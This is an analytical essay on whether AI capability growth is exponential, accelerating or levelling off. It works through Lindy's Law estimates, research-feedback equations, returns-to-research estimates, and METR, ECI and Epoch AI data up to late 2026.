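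In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Scott Alexander gave Ge and colleagues first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next AI model landed far above their curve. Second place went to the World Energy Outlook, which repeatedly forecast that additions of solar power would level off, but they kept growing. United Nations projections of birth rates came third. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the UN repeatedly predicted too early that the decline was about to ease.

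These cases show that experts can predict a levelling-off too early many times in a row, but not how often that happens, because Alexander picked them for being wrong. Examples of the opposite mistake are also easy to find. Anyone who extrapolated the growth of world population in 1970, or of processor clock speeds in 2004, predicted far too much growth. Alexander accepts that every exponential ends eventually, but he objects to forecasters who assume that it is ending just as they make their analysis.

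### A 22% chance of ending within two years

Alexander proposes Lindy's Law as the default for a trend whose causes nobody understands. Under this rule, we should expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the start of rapid AI progress to 2019, seven years before he was writing, and calculates a 22% chance that it will end within two more years.

The calculation treats the present as a random moment in the trend's life. The share of that life already past is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A trend that has lasted T years will last at least s more if that share is below T/(T + s), so

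chance of ending within s years = 1 − T/(T + s)

For T = 7 and s = 2, this is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The total lifetime follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, which has a very long tail.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer depends on the assumptions. This distribution has a median of seven more years and an infinite mean. Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". If he is referring to the mean, the exponent has to be 2, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%.

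The start date matters as much. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores began to rise faster around April 2024. If the trend is this faster growth, it was two years old when Alexander wrote, and the original formula gives it a 50% chance of ending within the next two years.

Sandberg and colleagues note that if we know nothing about the limit K except that it exceeds the present level, a similar Pareto distribution gives a median of twice that level. On a logistic curve, the inflection point would then be now. The same kind of reasoning therefore supports either seven more years of growth or an immediate slowdown, depending on whether we apply it to the date or the level. Sandberg and colleagues warn that it often guesses far too low when applied to the level. They allow its use for dating an inflection point, but only with caution, because people don't come across trends at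 random moments and are most likely to ask how long a trend will last when it is already impressive.

The 22% estimate is the chance that the exponential trend ends in any way, not only in a plateau. If horizons began to grow hyperbolically next year, that would also end the trend. Alexander offers the rule only to people who treat AI as a black box, and thinks a model of what drives progress is better if someone has one.

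### Growth as a chain of S-curves

The sceptics' best argument is that every physical process has limits, and long growth may come from a series of technologies that each follow their own sigmoid. This argument doesn't depend on any fitted curve. Alexander's example is the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of propulsion, including propellers and turbojets. Each improved quickly and then reached its limits. The last levelled off at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor. A series of technologies can therefore end well below what physics allows.

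A simple calculation shows what such a chain needs to keep going. Suppose that each technology eventually multiplies capability by 32, which is five doublings, and that a new one arrives every 30 months. Over the long run,

average doubling time = time between arrivals / doublings per technology

which here is 6 months. If the arrivals are regular and overlap enough, the total looks exponential. If they come closer and closer together, or each brings more doublings than the last, growth is hyper-exponential. If one arrives three years late, growth pauses for about three years, and if none arrives, the pause is permanent. The record up to the last arrival could be the same in all these cases.

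Ge and colleagues make a similar point about reasoning models. They think that forecasting continued exponential growth amounts to predicting that breakthroughs of that size will keep coming, and that we can determine whether another is due only from knowledge of the field, not from the data. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, likewise attributes much of the recent gain to additions such as code interpreters and tools for checking answers rather than to larger models. If so, scaling alone did not produce the steady line, and its past steadiness is weaker evidence about the future.

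The argument is weak because it doesn't establish when growth will end or at what level. Ord points out that a plateau could lie many orders of magnitude above the starting point, in which case even a hyperbola that fits only briefly could describe an enormous range of capabilities. The claim that all growth ends is consistent with a limit at a horizon of ten hours or ten thousand years. The argument also doesn't establish the length of the gaps between technologies, which could last months or decades.

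Evidence about what drives progress can help a little in locating a limit. According to Infobae, METR found no major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. But METR said it had no confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This is a serious objection to applying METR's growth rate to ordinary work. It isn't yet evidence of a limit, because a growth rate can be low without falling, and four months is too short to show a fall.

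### When the test reaches its ceiling

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they flatten even while capability rises steadily. Under the ECI's equation, the inflection point comes when the AI model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If capability rises by one unit a year, a benchmark that is three units harder than another reaches its inflection point three years later for the same series of AI models, so the date depends on the benchmark's difficulty. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding that many benchmarks recently showed both faster gains and saturation, and they take this as a sign of rapid progress.

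METR's horizons have no mathematical ceiling, but METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours with which to measure them. Suppose a few tasks are faulty, so every AI model fails them. Once the leading models succeed at all the others, their results and estimated horizons would stop changing, even if the next model were ten times better. The graph would then flatten at a height set by the test.

METR's estimates have become very uncertain near the top of the test instead of levelling off. In response to claims that the graph is "broken", Marcus says there is still plenty of room at 80% or 95% success. The scores do leave room, but METR's 80% horizons are uncertain too.

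New tasks can help distinguish the two explanations. If models that score about the same on the old test differ again on a harder one, with newer models ahead by the usual margin, the old test had reached its ceiling. If they still score about the same on the harder test, and on others that none of them is close to solving, ability itself has probably stopped growing. Researchers have to run both older and newer models on the new test, because the latest model's horizon alone doesn't give a growth rate.

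## Temporary boosts and lasting feedback

When a growth rate really has risen, it may stay at its new level, fall back or keep rising. Past data rarely show which will happen, but the cause of the rise can help predict it. Some causes run out, often after a time we can roughly estimate. But if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, this feedback could keep raising the growth rate without another outside boost. Whether it does depends mainly on how quickly research gets harder.

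### Causes that run out

A new training method often starts with a tiny share of the budget. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI model by rewarding its successful attempts, still had a tiny share in 2024, so AI companies could multiply the compute they spent on it without raising the cost of a whole training run much. *METR Time Horizons* argues that this increase explains much of the faster growth since 2024, and that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of the compute.

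Simple arithmetic limits how long such a boost can last. If an input starts with a share s of the total and grows at rate g₁ while the total grows at rate g₂, it reaches 100% of the total after

ln(1/s) / (g₁ − g₂)

Suppose that reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and that its share grows tenfold a year. The share is 10% after one year and 100% after two. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so in this example reinforcement-learning compute would grow 40-fold a year for two years and fourfold a year after that. (The starting share and its growth are invented. A real company would also stop well before 100%, since it needs compute for the rest of training.)

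A temporary boost can produce a permanent gain. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 would leave time horizons about ten times longer than they would otherwise be. That equals two years of progress at the old pace. If the old pace then returns, the logarithmic plot shows two parallel lines joined by a steeper stretch.

The timing favours this explanation of the 2024 speed-up over feedback. The faster trend in the ECI began around April 2024. But AI systems still wrote only a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

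One unusually large training run brings forward progress that would have come anyway. On Anthropic's in-house index, the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to show about six months of progress in two months. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that Anthropic raised its training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. If training compute normally grows fourfold a year, a fivefold jump equals 14 months of growth. Unless training compute keeps growing from the new level, the next few AI models will improve less than usual, and progress will return to its earlier trend.

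Todd's other favoured explanation is that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI and caught up. A company that starts a year behind the leaders and draws level within a year makes two years' progress in one, but it can't repeat that gain once it has caught up. A chart of its own models would bend upwards during that year, while a chart of the best models from all companies would stay straight.

### Adding two exponentials

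A total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts has a rising growth rate. Suppose one firm has revenue of 1 and grows tenfold a year, while another has revenue of 4 and grows 3.5-fold a year.

| Year | Faster firm | Slower firm | Total | Growth of the total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 24 | 4.8-fold |
| 2 | 100 | 49 | 149 | 6.2-fold |
| 3 | 1,000 | 172 | 1,172 | 7.9-fold |
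| 4 | 10,000 | 600 | 10,600 | 9.0-fold |
| 5 | 100,000 | 2,101 | 102,101 | 9.6-fold |

Both firms grow exponentially throughout, but the growth rate of the total rises every year. It is an average of the two firms' rates, weighted by size, and the faster firm's weight keeps increasing. If the faster firm has a share w of the total and the firms' growth rates are g₁ and g₂, then

g = w·g₁ + (1 − w)·g₂

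dg/dt = w·(1 − w)·(g₁ − g₂)²

The second line can't be negative, so the growth rate of a sum of exponentials with different rates always rises. It rises fastest when the two parts are equal, which happens here after about 16 months. As w approaches 1, the growth rate levels off and the total approaches tenfold growth.

A statistical test that finds a rising growth rate in such a total is correct. But fitting a hyperbola and extrapolating it would be a mistake, because the total can never grow faster than its fastest-growing part. Plotting the parts separately avoids this mistake, but it requires published data for each part.

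### AI revenue up to early 2026

The example resembles the real history of AI revenue. Todd added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic's growing share.

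Changing shares don't explain all of the acceleration. In the example, annual growth rises from 4.8-fold to 6.2-fold and takes another year to reach 7.9-fold, while growth in the real total went almost directly from 4.7-fold to 8-fold. Anthropic's own growth had also sped up, and its revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81-fold. Todd doubted that this could last, since there was not enough compute to serve that many customers.

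For Todd, the crucial question was whether Anthropic would keep growing about tenfold a year once it made up most of the total, or slow to OpenAI's pace because it could no longer take market share. AI as a whole would accelerate only in the first case. Even then, the total would settle into growing about tenfold a year, a steeper exponential, unless Anthropic's own growth rate kept rising.

### When software improves the research that produces it

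Economists have a standard equation for research that feeds on its own results. Applied to AI, it is

(dS/dt) / S = c·R^λ·S^(−β)

S is the level of software, measured by how much AI work a given amount of computing hardware can do. R is research effort, measured as the number of equally productive researchers, human or AI. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the effect of adding researchers. Doubling their number doubles the growth rate of software if λ is 1 but less than doubles it if λ is lower, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 2^β. The constant c sets the units.

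As long as humans do the research, R doesn't depend on S. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate g_R, the growth rate of software eventually settles at λ·g_R/β. So under this equation, steady exponential progress requires a workforce that keeps growing.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and that the stock of computer chips is fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R = k·S for some constant k. Substituting this gives

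(dS/dt) / S = a·S^(λ−β), where a = c·k^λ

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is hyper-exponential. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows.

For a case on each side, set S = 1 at the start and let software initially double every six months, so that a = 1.39 per year. With λ = 1 and β = 0.75, the solution is the hyperbola

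S = 1 / (1 − 0.25·a·t)⁴

which reaches infinity after 4/a, or 2.9 years. With the exponents swapped, λ = 0.75 and β = 1, it is

S = (1 + 0.25·a·t)⁴

which never reaches infinity and eventually falls behind every exponential.

| Years | λ = 1, β = 0.75 | λ = β | λ = 0.75, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 113 | 16 | 8.2 |
| 2.5 | 3,140 | 32 | 12 |

Feedback has a large effect even in the last column. With a fixed number of researchers and β = 1, S would grow linearly and reach about 15 after ten years. With feedback it reaches about 400, but its growth rate falls the whole time, from 1.39 per year to 0.31. So AI could take over AI research completely and make it far more productive than it would be with a fixed human workforce, and the growth rate would still fall.

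Researchers usually express the threshold as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Growth is hyper-exponential if r is above 1. Each time total research effort to date doubles, software doubles r times. World population may once have grown nearly hyperbolically through a similar loop, in which more people had more ideas, which supported more people.

### Why a constant speed-up is not enough

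If AI assistance makes all AI progress twice as fast and the speed-up stays constant, growth is still exponential, with half the doubling time. Growth is hyper-exponential only if the speed-up keeps rising.

Doubling research effort once achieves even less, because ideas get harder to find sooner. In the equation for human researchers, doubling R immediately multiplies the growth rate of software by 2^λ. As software pulls ahead of where it would have been, further ideas become harder to find, and the growth rate drifts back to λ·g_R/β. In the long run, S is 2^r times as high as it would have been without the doubling. With r = 1, permanently doubling every researcher's productivity produces one extra doubling of software and no lasting increase in the growth rate.

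The full loop avoids this only because each improvement in software raises R again. A report that AI has made researchers twice as productive is therefore weak evidence about the shape of the curve. The shape depends on how much further their productivity rises with the next AI model, and on whether that increase outweighs the growing difficulty of the research.

### Compute that does not grow with the workforce

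Researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to run AI colleagues. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, include this by splitting research effort into two inputs:

R = K^ε·L^(1−ε)

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of human and AI labour, and ε is the weight of compute. If K is fixed and L grows in proportion to S, then R grows only as S^(1−ε), and the condition for hyper-exponential growth changes from r > 1 to

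(1 − ε)·r > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimate ε at about two-thirds, based on compute's share of research spending. With that value, r would have to exceed 3, and doubling the number of AI researchers would raise research effort by only 26%. Similarly, in Todd's figures, a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would, on that view, speed up progress only about 1.2-fold.

That formula assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if this substitution is easier or harder. If it is easy, the original condition λ > β applies again. If compute and labour are strong complements, so that neither is much use without the other, a fixed stock of compute caps R. Growth could then keep accelerating only if β were negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case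 a constant human workforce would already have been enough for an explosion, so AI researchers wouldn't be the deciding factor.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence on which case is right as inconclusive. One unknown is whether larger AI models need larger experiments. If the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to that of the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that better methods could save a lot of compute.

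In reality, the stock of compute isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add a second loop, in which better AI earns more money, the money buys more chips, and the chips produce better AI. This second loop could sustain an acceleration when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, but it is much slower, because software improvements can go into use almost immediately while new chips and data centres take years.

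### Work that AI can't yet do

Tasks that only humans can do limit the loop in another way. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) treats AI research as a large collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of tasks it can perform at all.

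Suppose AI can do 90% of the work and all the human researchers move to the remaining 10%. If the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, unlimited AI labour would raise research output to at most ten times the human-only level. Under Tadepalli's central assumption, abundant work on some tasks can partly make up for scarce work on others, which raises the limit to roughly 370 times. In both cases, acceleration can continue only if the human share of the work keeps shrinking fast enough to raise the limit.

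Acceleration also doesn't last if AI can do more and more kinds of task but doesn't become more efficient. The company then has to spread the same compute over more work, so the AI workforce doesn't grow and can't keep up as ideas get harder to find. A lasting acceleration in Tadepalli's model therefore requires both kinds of progress to pass a threshold of 1.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and the distribution of task lengths in METR's test. Each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60% of the research work left to humans. On that basis the capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, which is probably enough. The distribution is the weak point, because METR chose its tasks to test AI models over a wide range of lengths, and the mix of short and long work in an AI company could be quite different.

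Cunningham and colleagues show how uneven help from AI could produce a "growth spurt" that looks like the beginning of an explosion. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI helps to improve only the second. If every three months AI halves the compute that the second process needs, the total falls by 25%, then 17%, 10% and 6%. The total never falls below half its original level, however efficient the second process becomes. AI may well help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and some of that work has little room for improvement. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

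AI could also get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting rapidly better at most other work. Data could cause this split. Chan and colleagues note that AI models can generate their own training data where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, but progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and costlier real-world results. A measure of AI's ability to improve algorithms would then grow hyper-exponentially while a measure of its ability in other work stayed exponential.

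### Experiments and training runs take time

In the feedback equation, improvement is continuous, so each small gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a new AI model has to be designed, trained and tested before it can help with its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and argues that it largely determines how an explosion would end.

Suppose that each round doubles S and that the first takes 12 months, nine for research and three for a training run. AI halves the research time from each round to the next but can't shorten the training run. The rounds then take 12, 7.5, 5.3, 4.1 and 3.6 months, approaching 3 months. The doubling times shrink markedly for more than two and a half years, so a curve fitted to that period would show hyper-exponential growth. After that, growth is practically exponential, at four times the initial rate. If there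 were no training run and the entire 12-month round halved each time, S would reach infinity at month 24.

However, a minimum generation time doesn't always end the acceleration. If S doubles in one round, quadruples in the next and grows 16-fold in the one after that, growth is double exponential, and therefore still hyper-exponential, even if every round takes three months. The minimum does rule out S becoming infinite at a finite date.

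The minimum depends on the kind of improvement. Ord's examples range from seconds, for rewriting the software that surrounds an AI model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. The fast loops probably run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. According to Chan and colleagues, frontier training runs can take three months or more, but companies can partly avoid this delay by continuing to improve the same model after its main training instead of starting again.

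### Estimates of the returns to research

The equation for a steadily growing workforce offers a way to estimate r. If software and research effort have both grown at constant rates, then

r = λ/β = (growth rate of software) / (growth rate of research effort)

If software doubles as often as the research effort, r is 1, which is the threshold. Recent estimates of r are close to 1 or somewhat above it.

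| Estimate | Central value of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, mainly the efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Earlier estimate for computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Three of the four intervals include 1. For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes r 0.31. Software research would therefore need much stronger feedback than research in general for its r to exceed 1.

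The rows don't all measure the same thing. Ho and Whitfill's two figures use the compute needed to train an AI model to a given standard, and the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. But how many AI researchers a company can run depends on the cost of running a trained model. Tadepalli gives most weight to that cost, which algorithmic progress reduces at a rate of 1.17 per year by the most direct estimate. Combining that estimate with three based on training lowers the rate to 0.92. Dividing that rate by 0.86, the growth rate of staff at AI companies, gives 1.07, compared with 1.36 from the most direct estimate alone.

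Tadepalli then drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges for all the inputs. Both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since the ranges reflect the spread of published evidence and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training. The more useful result is that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

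When r is above 1, its value alone doesn't determine how quickly growth would accelerate, because the speed depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio, r. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. With λ = 0.70 and β = 0.50, r is practically the same, but the tenfold speed-up would take about 31 months. A λ above 1 is also surprising, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, whereas economists usually assume that the pace less than doubles.

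Ho and Whitfill give several reasons to doubt their own estimates. They measured research effort by counting papers on language models, which misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique that most language models now use. Their equation comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an explosion would multiply that effort many times over within a few years. When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and compute instead, their figures implied an r of about 0.96. Their allowance for fixed compute then divides every estimate by three, which puts all of them below 1.

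Another reason to think the historical figures are too high is that compute grew rapidly over the same years, and some inventions help mainly at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a few such inventions, together with better data, may account for much of what researchers have counted as algorithmic progress. With a fixed stock of compute, those gains would have been smaller. However, Chan and colleagues point out that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and that a more intelligent AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Both would make the true r higher than estimated.

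Cunningham and colleagues approach the threshold from another direction and ask how much each gain in capability helps research. They take r to be about 1 and estimate that multiplying software efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the ECI. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point then has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, or about 60% of what the loop needs. (The units of the ECI cancel out. If its points were half as large, both percentages would halve.)

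By this estimate, the feedback is real but was still too weak in 2026 to keep AI progress accelerating without growth in other inputs. The 9% is based largely on engineers' reports of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising. Two of them write in a METR research note (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

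## What AI capability and compute records show

### METR's record since 2019

METR's record of time horizons starts with GPT-2 in 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues, first appeared under that title in March 2025. By then, the horizons of the leading AI models had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also fitted a straight line and a hyperbola to the same models, but the exponential fit much better than either, according to METR's chart page. The record was therefore at first evidence against hyper-exponential growth.

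Even then, METR noticed that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. That estimate was based on only six models. If each had a typical error of half a doubling, a growth rate estimated from them over one year would have a standard error of about 0.7 doublings a year. Going from a doubling every seven months to one every four adds 1.3 doublings a year, which is less than two standard errors.

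In August 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Hyper-exponential growth would produce shortening doubling times like these, but the last two figures each rest on a year of AI models or less. Greenblatt wasn't very impressed, because GPT-5 reached a horizon of only a little over two hours. There had been fairly good arguments for expecting eight hours by that summer, since companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate.

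In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its test, removed 15 and changed 53, then recalculated the doubling times. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals, which METR gives for only some of the figures.

| AI models released from | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
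| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR notes that when the old measurements of the three oldest models are added to the new ones, the points from 2019 onward fit a straight line slightly less well, as they would if the trend had begun to bend.

On the original tasks, the interval for models since 2023 easily includes the whole record's doubling time of 196 days, so those data are compatible with no speed-up. On the enlarged set, the upper end of the interval is 161 days. Much of the evidence for a speed-up since 2023 therefore came from changing the tasks. METR considers the new set an improvement, and it probably is, but the result shows that the evidence for a speed-up was borderline.

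METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but it attributes only a small share of the revision to that change. It ran five AI models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. The results didn't shift in a consistent direction: under the new software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164.

The doubling time since 2024 is about three to four months, depending on the tasks. A later correction to METR's calculations barely changed the trend since 2023. According to Metavert, the doubling time is now 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158 days.

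The last AI model METR added to the public chart, on 8 May 2026, was the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the leading horizon was exactly 16 hours in April, by December it would be about 38 hours at a doubling time of 196 days, 58 hours at 131 days, and more than 100 hours at 89 days. The longest tasks METR used for that chart take about 30 hours, so on any of these trends the best AI models now exceed what the test can measure, and it can't be used to tell the trends apart.

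Extending the chart takes new tasks and a lot of checking. For each AI model, METR carries out roughly 1,000 runs, and several people review any that look like cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, even when the tasks already exist. Kinniment and colleagues have since tested AI models on much longer tasks. The full title of their November report, listed on METR's home page, adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

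### The 2024 bend in the ECI

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the two years to late 2025 as over the two years before, with the rate increasing by 90% around April 2024. For METR's time horizons, it found a 40% increase in the growth rate around October 2024. Both results describe a change from one constant rate to a higher one, which for time horizons means piecewise exponential growth.

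How much the pace increased depends heavily on which early model is used as the starting point. The record score rose from 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. Google's GLaM held the record in December 2021 with 109.0. The pace from GLaM to GPT-4 Turbo was 7.8 points a year, which means the rate then roughly doubled. But GPT-3.5 came out only three months after GLaM and scored 118.6. If the earlier pace is measured from GPT-3.5 instead, it was 4.2 points a year, and the rate quadrupled. The confidence interval for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122, so either answer is possible.

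The April date looks too early for reasoning models to be the cause, since OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first one, in September 2024. However, a fit made of two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump. Suppose that scores rise by 8 points a year, jump by 3 points in September 2024, and then rise by 15 points a year. Extended backwards, the later line meets the earlier one

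3 / (15 − 8) = 0.43 years

before the jump, which is in April. The fitted corner can therefore come about five months before the event that caused it.

OpenAI's progress shows less sign of another bend since then. On the company's in-house version of the ECI, its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian technology site iXBT reports both figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The 17% difference could easily come from the different models and the short period. Infobae reports that growth on Anthropic's own index has sped up much more, by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025.

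### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a study that tested directly whether AI progress had accelerated. It used four measures:

- the ECI, going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the enlarged task set
- an index of mathematical ability, which pools results on individual questions from several benchmarks
- a similar index built from WeirdML V2, in which AI models write code to classify data

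Epoch fitted eight curves to each. METR's horizons enter as logarithms, so a straight line means exponential growth.

| Curve fitted to the score | Formula | Growth it implies for METR's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Exponential |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | a + bt for each group | Exponential, with a jump and a new rate |
| Line with at most one corner | chosen by BIC | Exponential or piecewise exponential |
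| Line with a logarithmic term | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rate rises, but ever more slowly |
| Parabola | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rate rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Double exponential, plus a constant factor |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at a finite date |

Epoch compared the curves with an expanding-window test. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff, which is long enough to test forecasting but short enough to leave some data to check the forecasts against.

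Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions were the same in all of them. One version kept only record-setting models, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the best available score on each day. One held that score flat between records, and the other drew a line from each record to the next, which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress.

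On the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started from a higher level, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. If we take these results at face value, METR's record since 2023 is best described as a jump followed by exponential growth at a faster but constant rate.

However, other curves did nearly as well as the overall winner. Epoch tested this by leaving out one observation, or one block of days, at a time and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. On each of the three measures, several curves with a continuously rising rate also performed well, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The study is good evidence against a constant rate since 2023, but weak evidence for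 any particular alternative.

The single straight line was also at a disadvantage because, after a lasting jump like the one that reasoning models brought, it would have kept predicting scores that were too low. Epoch didn't include a version that starts each forecast from the latest observation, as Farmer and Lafond do. The separate lines do show a faster rate as well as a jump, but the faster line covers less than two years.

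None of the eight curves in Epoch's study is a sigmoid. Epoch allowed the parabola and the logarithmic term to bend only upwards, so a slowdown could show up only as a sudden change in slope or as a flatter line for reasoning models. The study therefore tests acceleration against steady growth and does not rule out a distant limit.

### Where AI progress did not accelerate

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because an AI model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools, and recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under those limits. The short record is another possible reason.

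The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Marcus argued in May 2026 that Mythos Preview's techniques probably work best where formal checking is possible. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than its headline result suggests. It also warns that "reasoning model" covers several changes that came at about the same time: more reinforcement learning, more computing power used for each answer, and written-out reasoning.

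*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what AI models can do without writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought, or CoT). On 43 benchmarks, models such as GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. On METR's tasks, where models may reason and use tools, the doubling time over the same years was closer to seven months. The benchmarks differ, but the contrast fits the idea that written reasoning and tools account for much of the faster growth.

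Time horizons also vary greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because AI models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Yet METR found similar exponential trends across the domains it studied.

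### Chip sales and the capacity to run agents

The growth of computing power doesn't depend on how tests are scored, and it has recently slowed rather than accelerated. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so the doubling time has lengthened from under five months to nine. But in November, Epoch estimated that the capacity to run AI agents on all AI chips sold to date had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026.

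Part of the difference comes from comparing sales with the total stock, whose growth takes a few years to fully reflect a slowdown in sales. Suppose sales grew sixfold a year until the start of 2024 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards, and no chips wore out. The total computing power of all chips ever sold would still have grown 3.9-fold in 2024, because the old total was small compared with the new sales, then 2.9-fold in 2025 and 2.6-fold in 2026.

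In the same example, the total grows about 2.7-fold in the year to mid-2026. To reach 4.6-fold, each unit of computing power would also have to become about 1.7 times as useful for running agents. Epoch attributes much of the faster growth to newer chips and expects the pace to slow.

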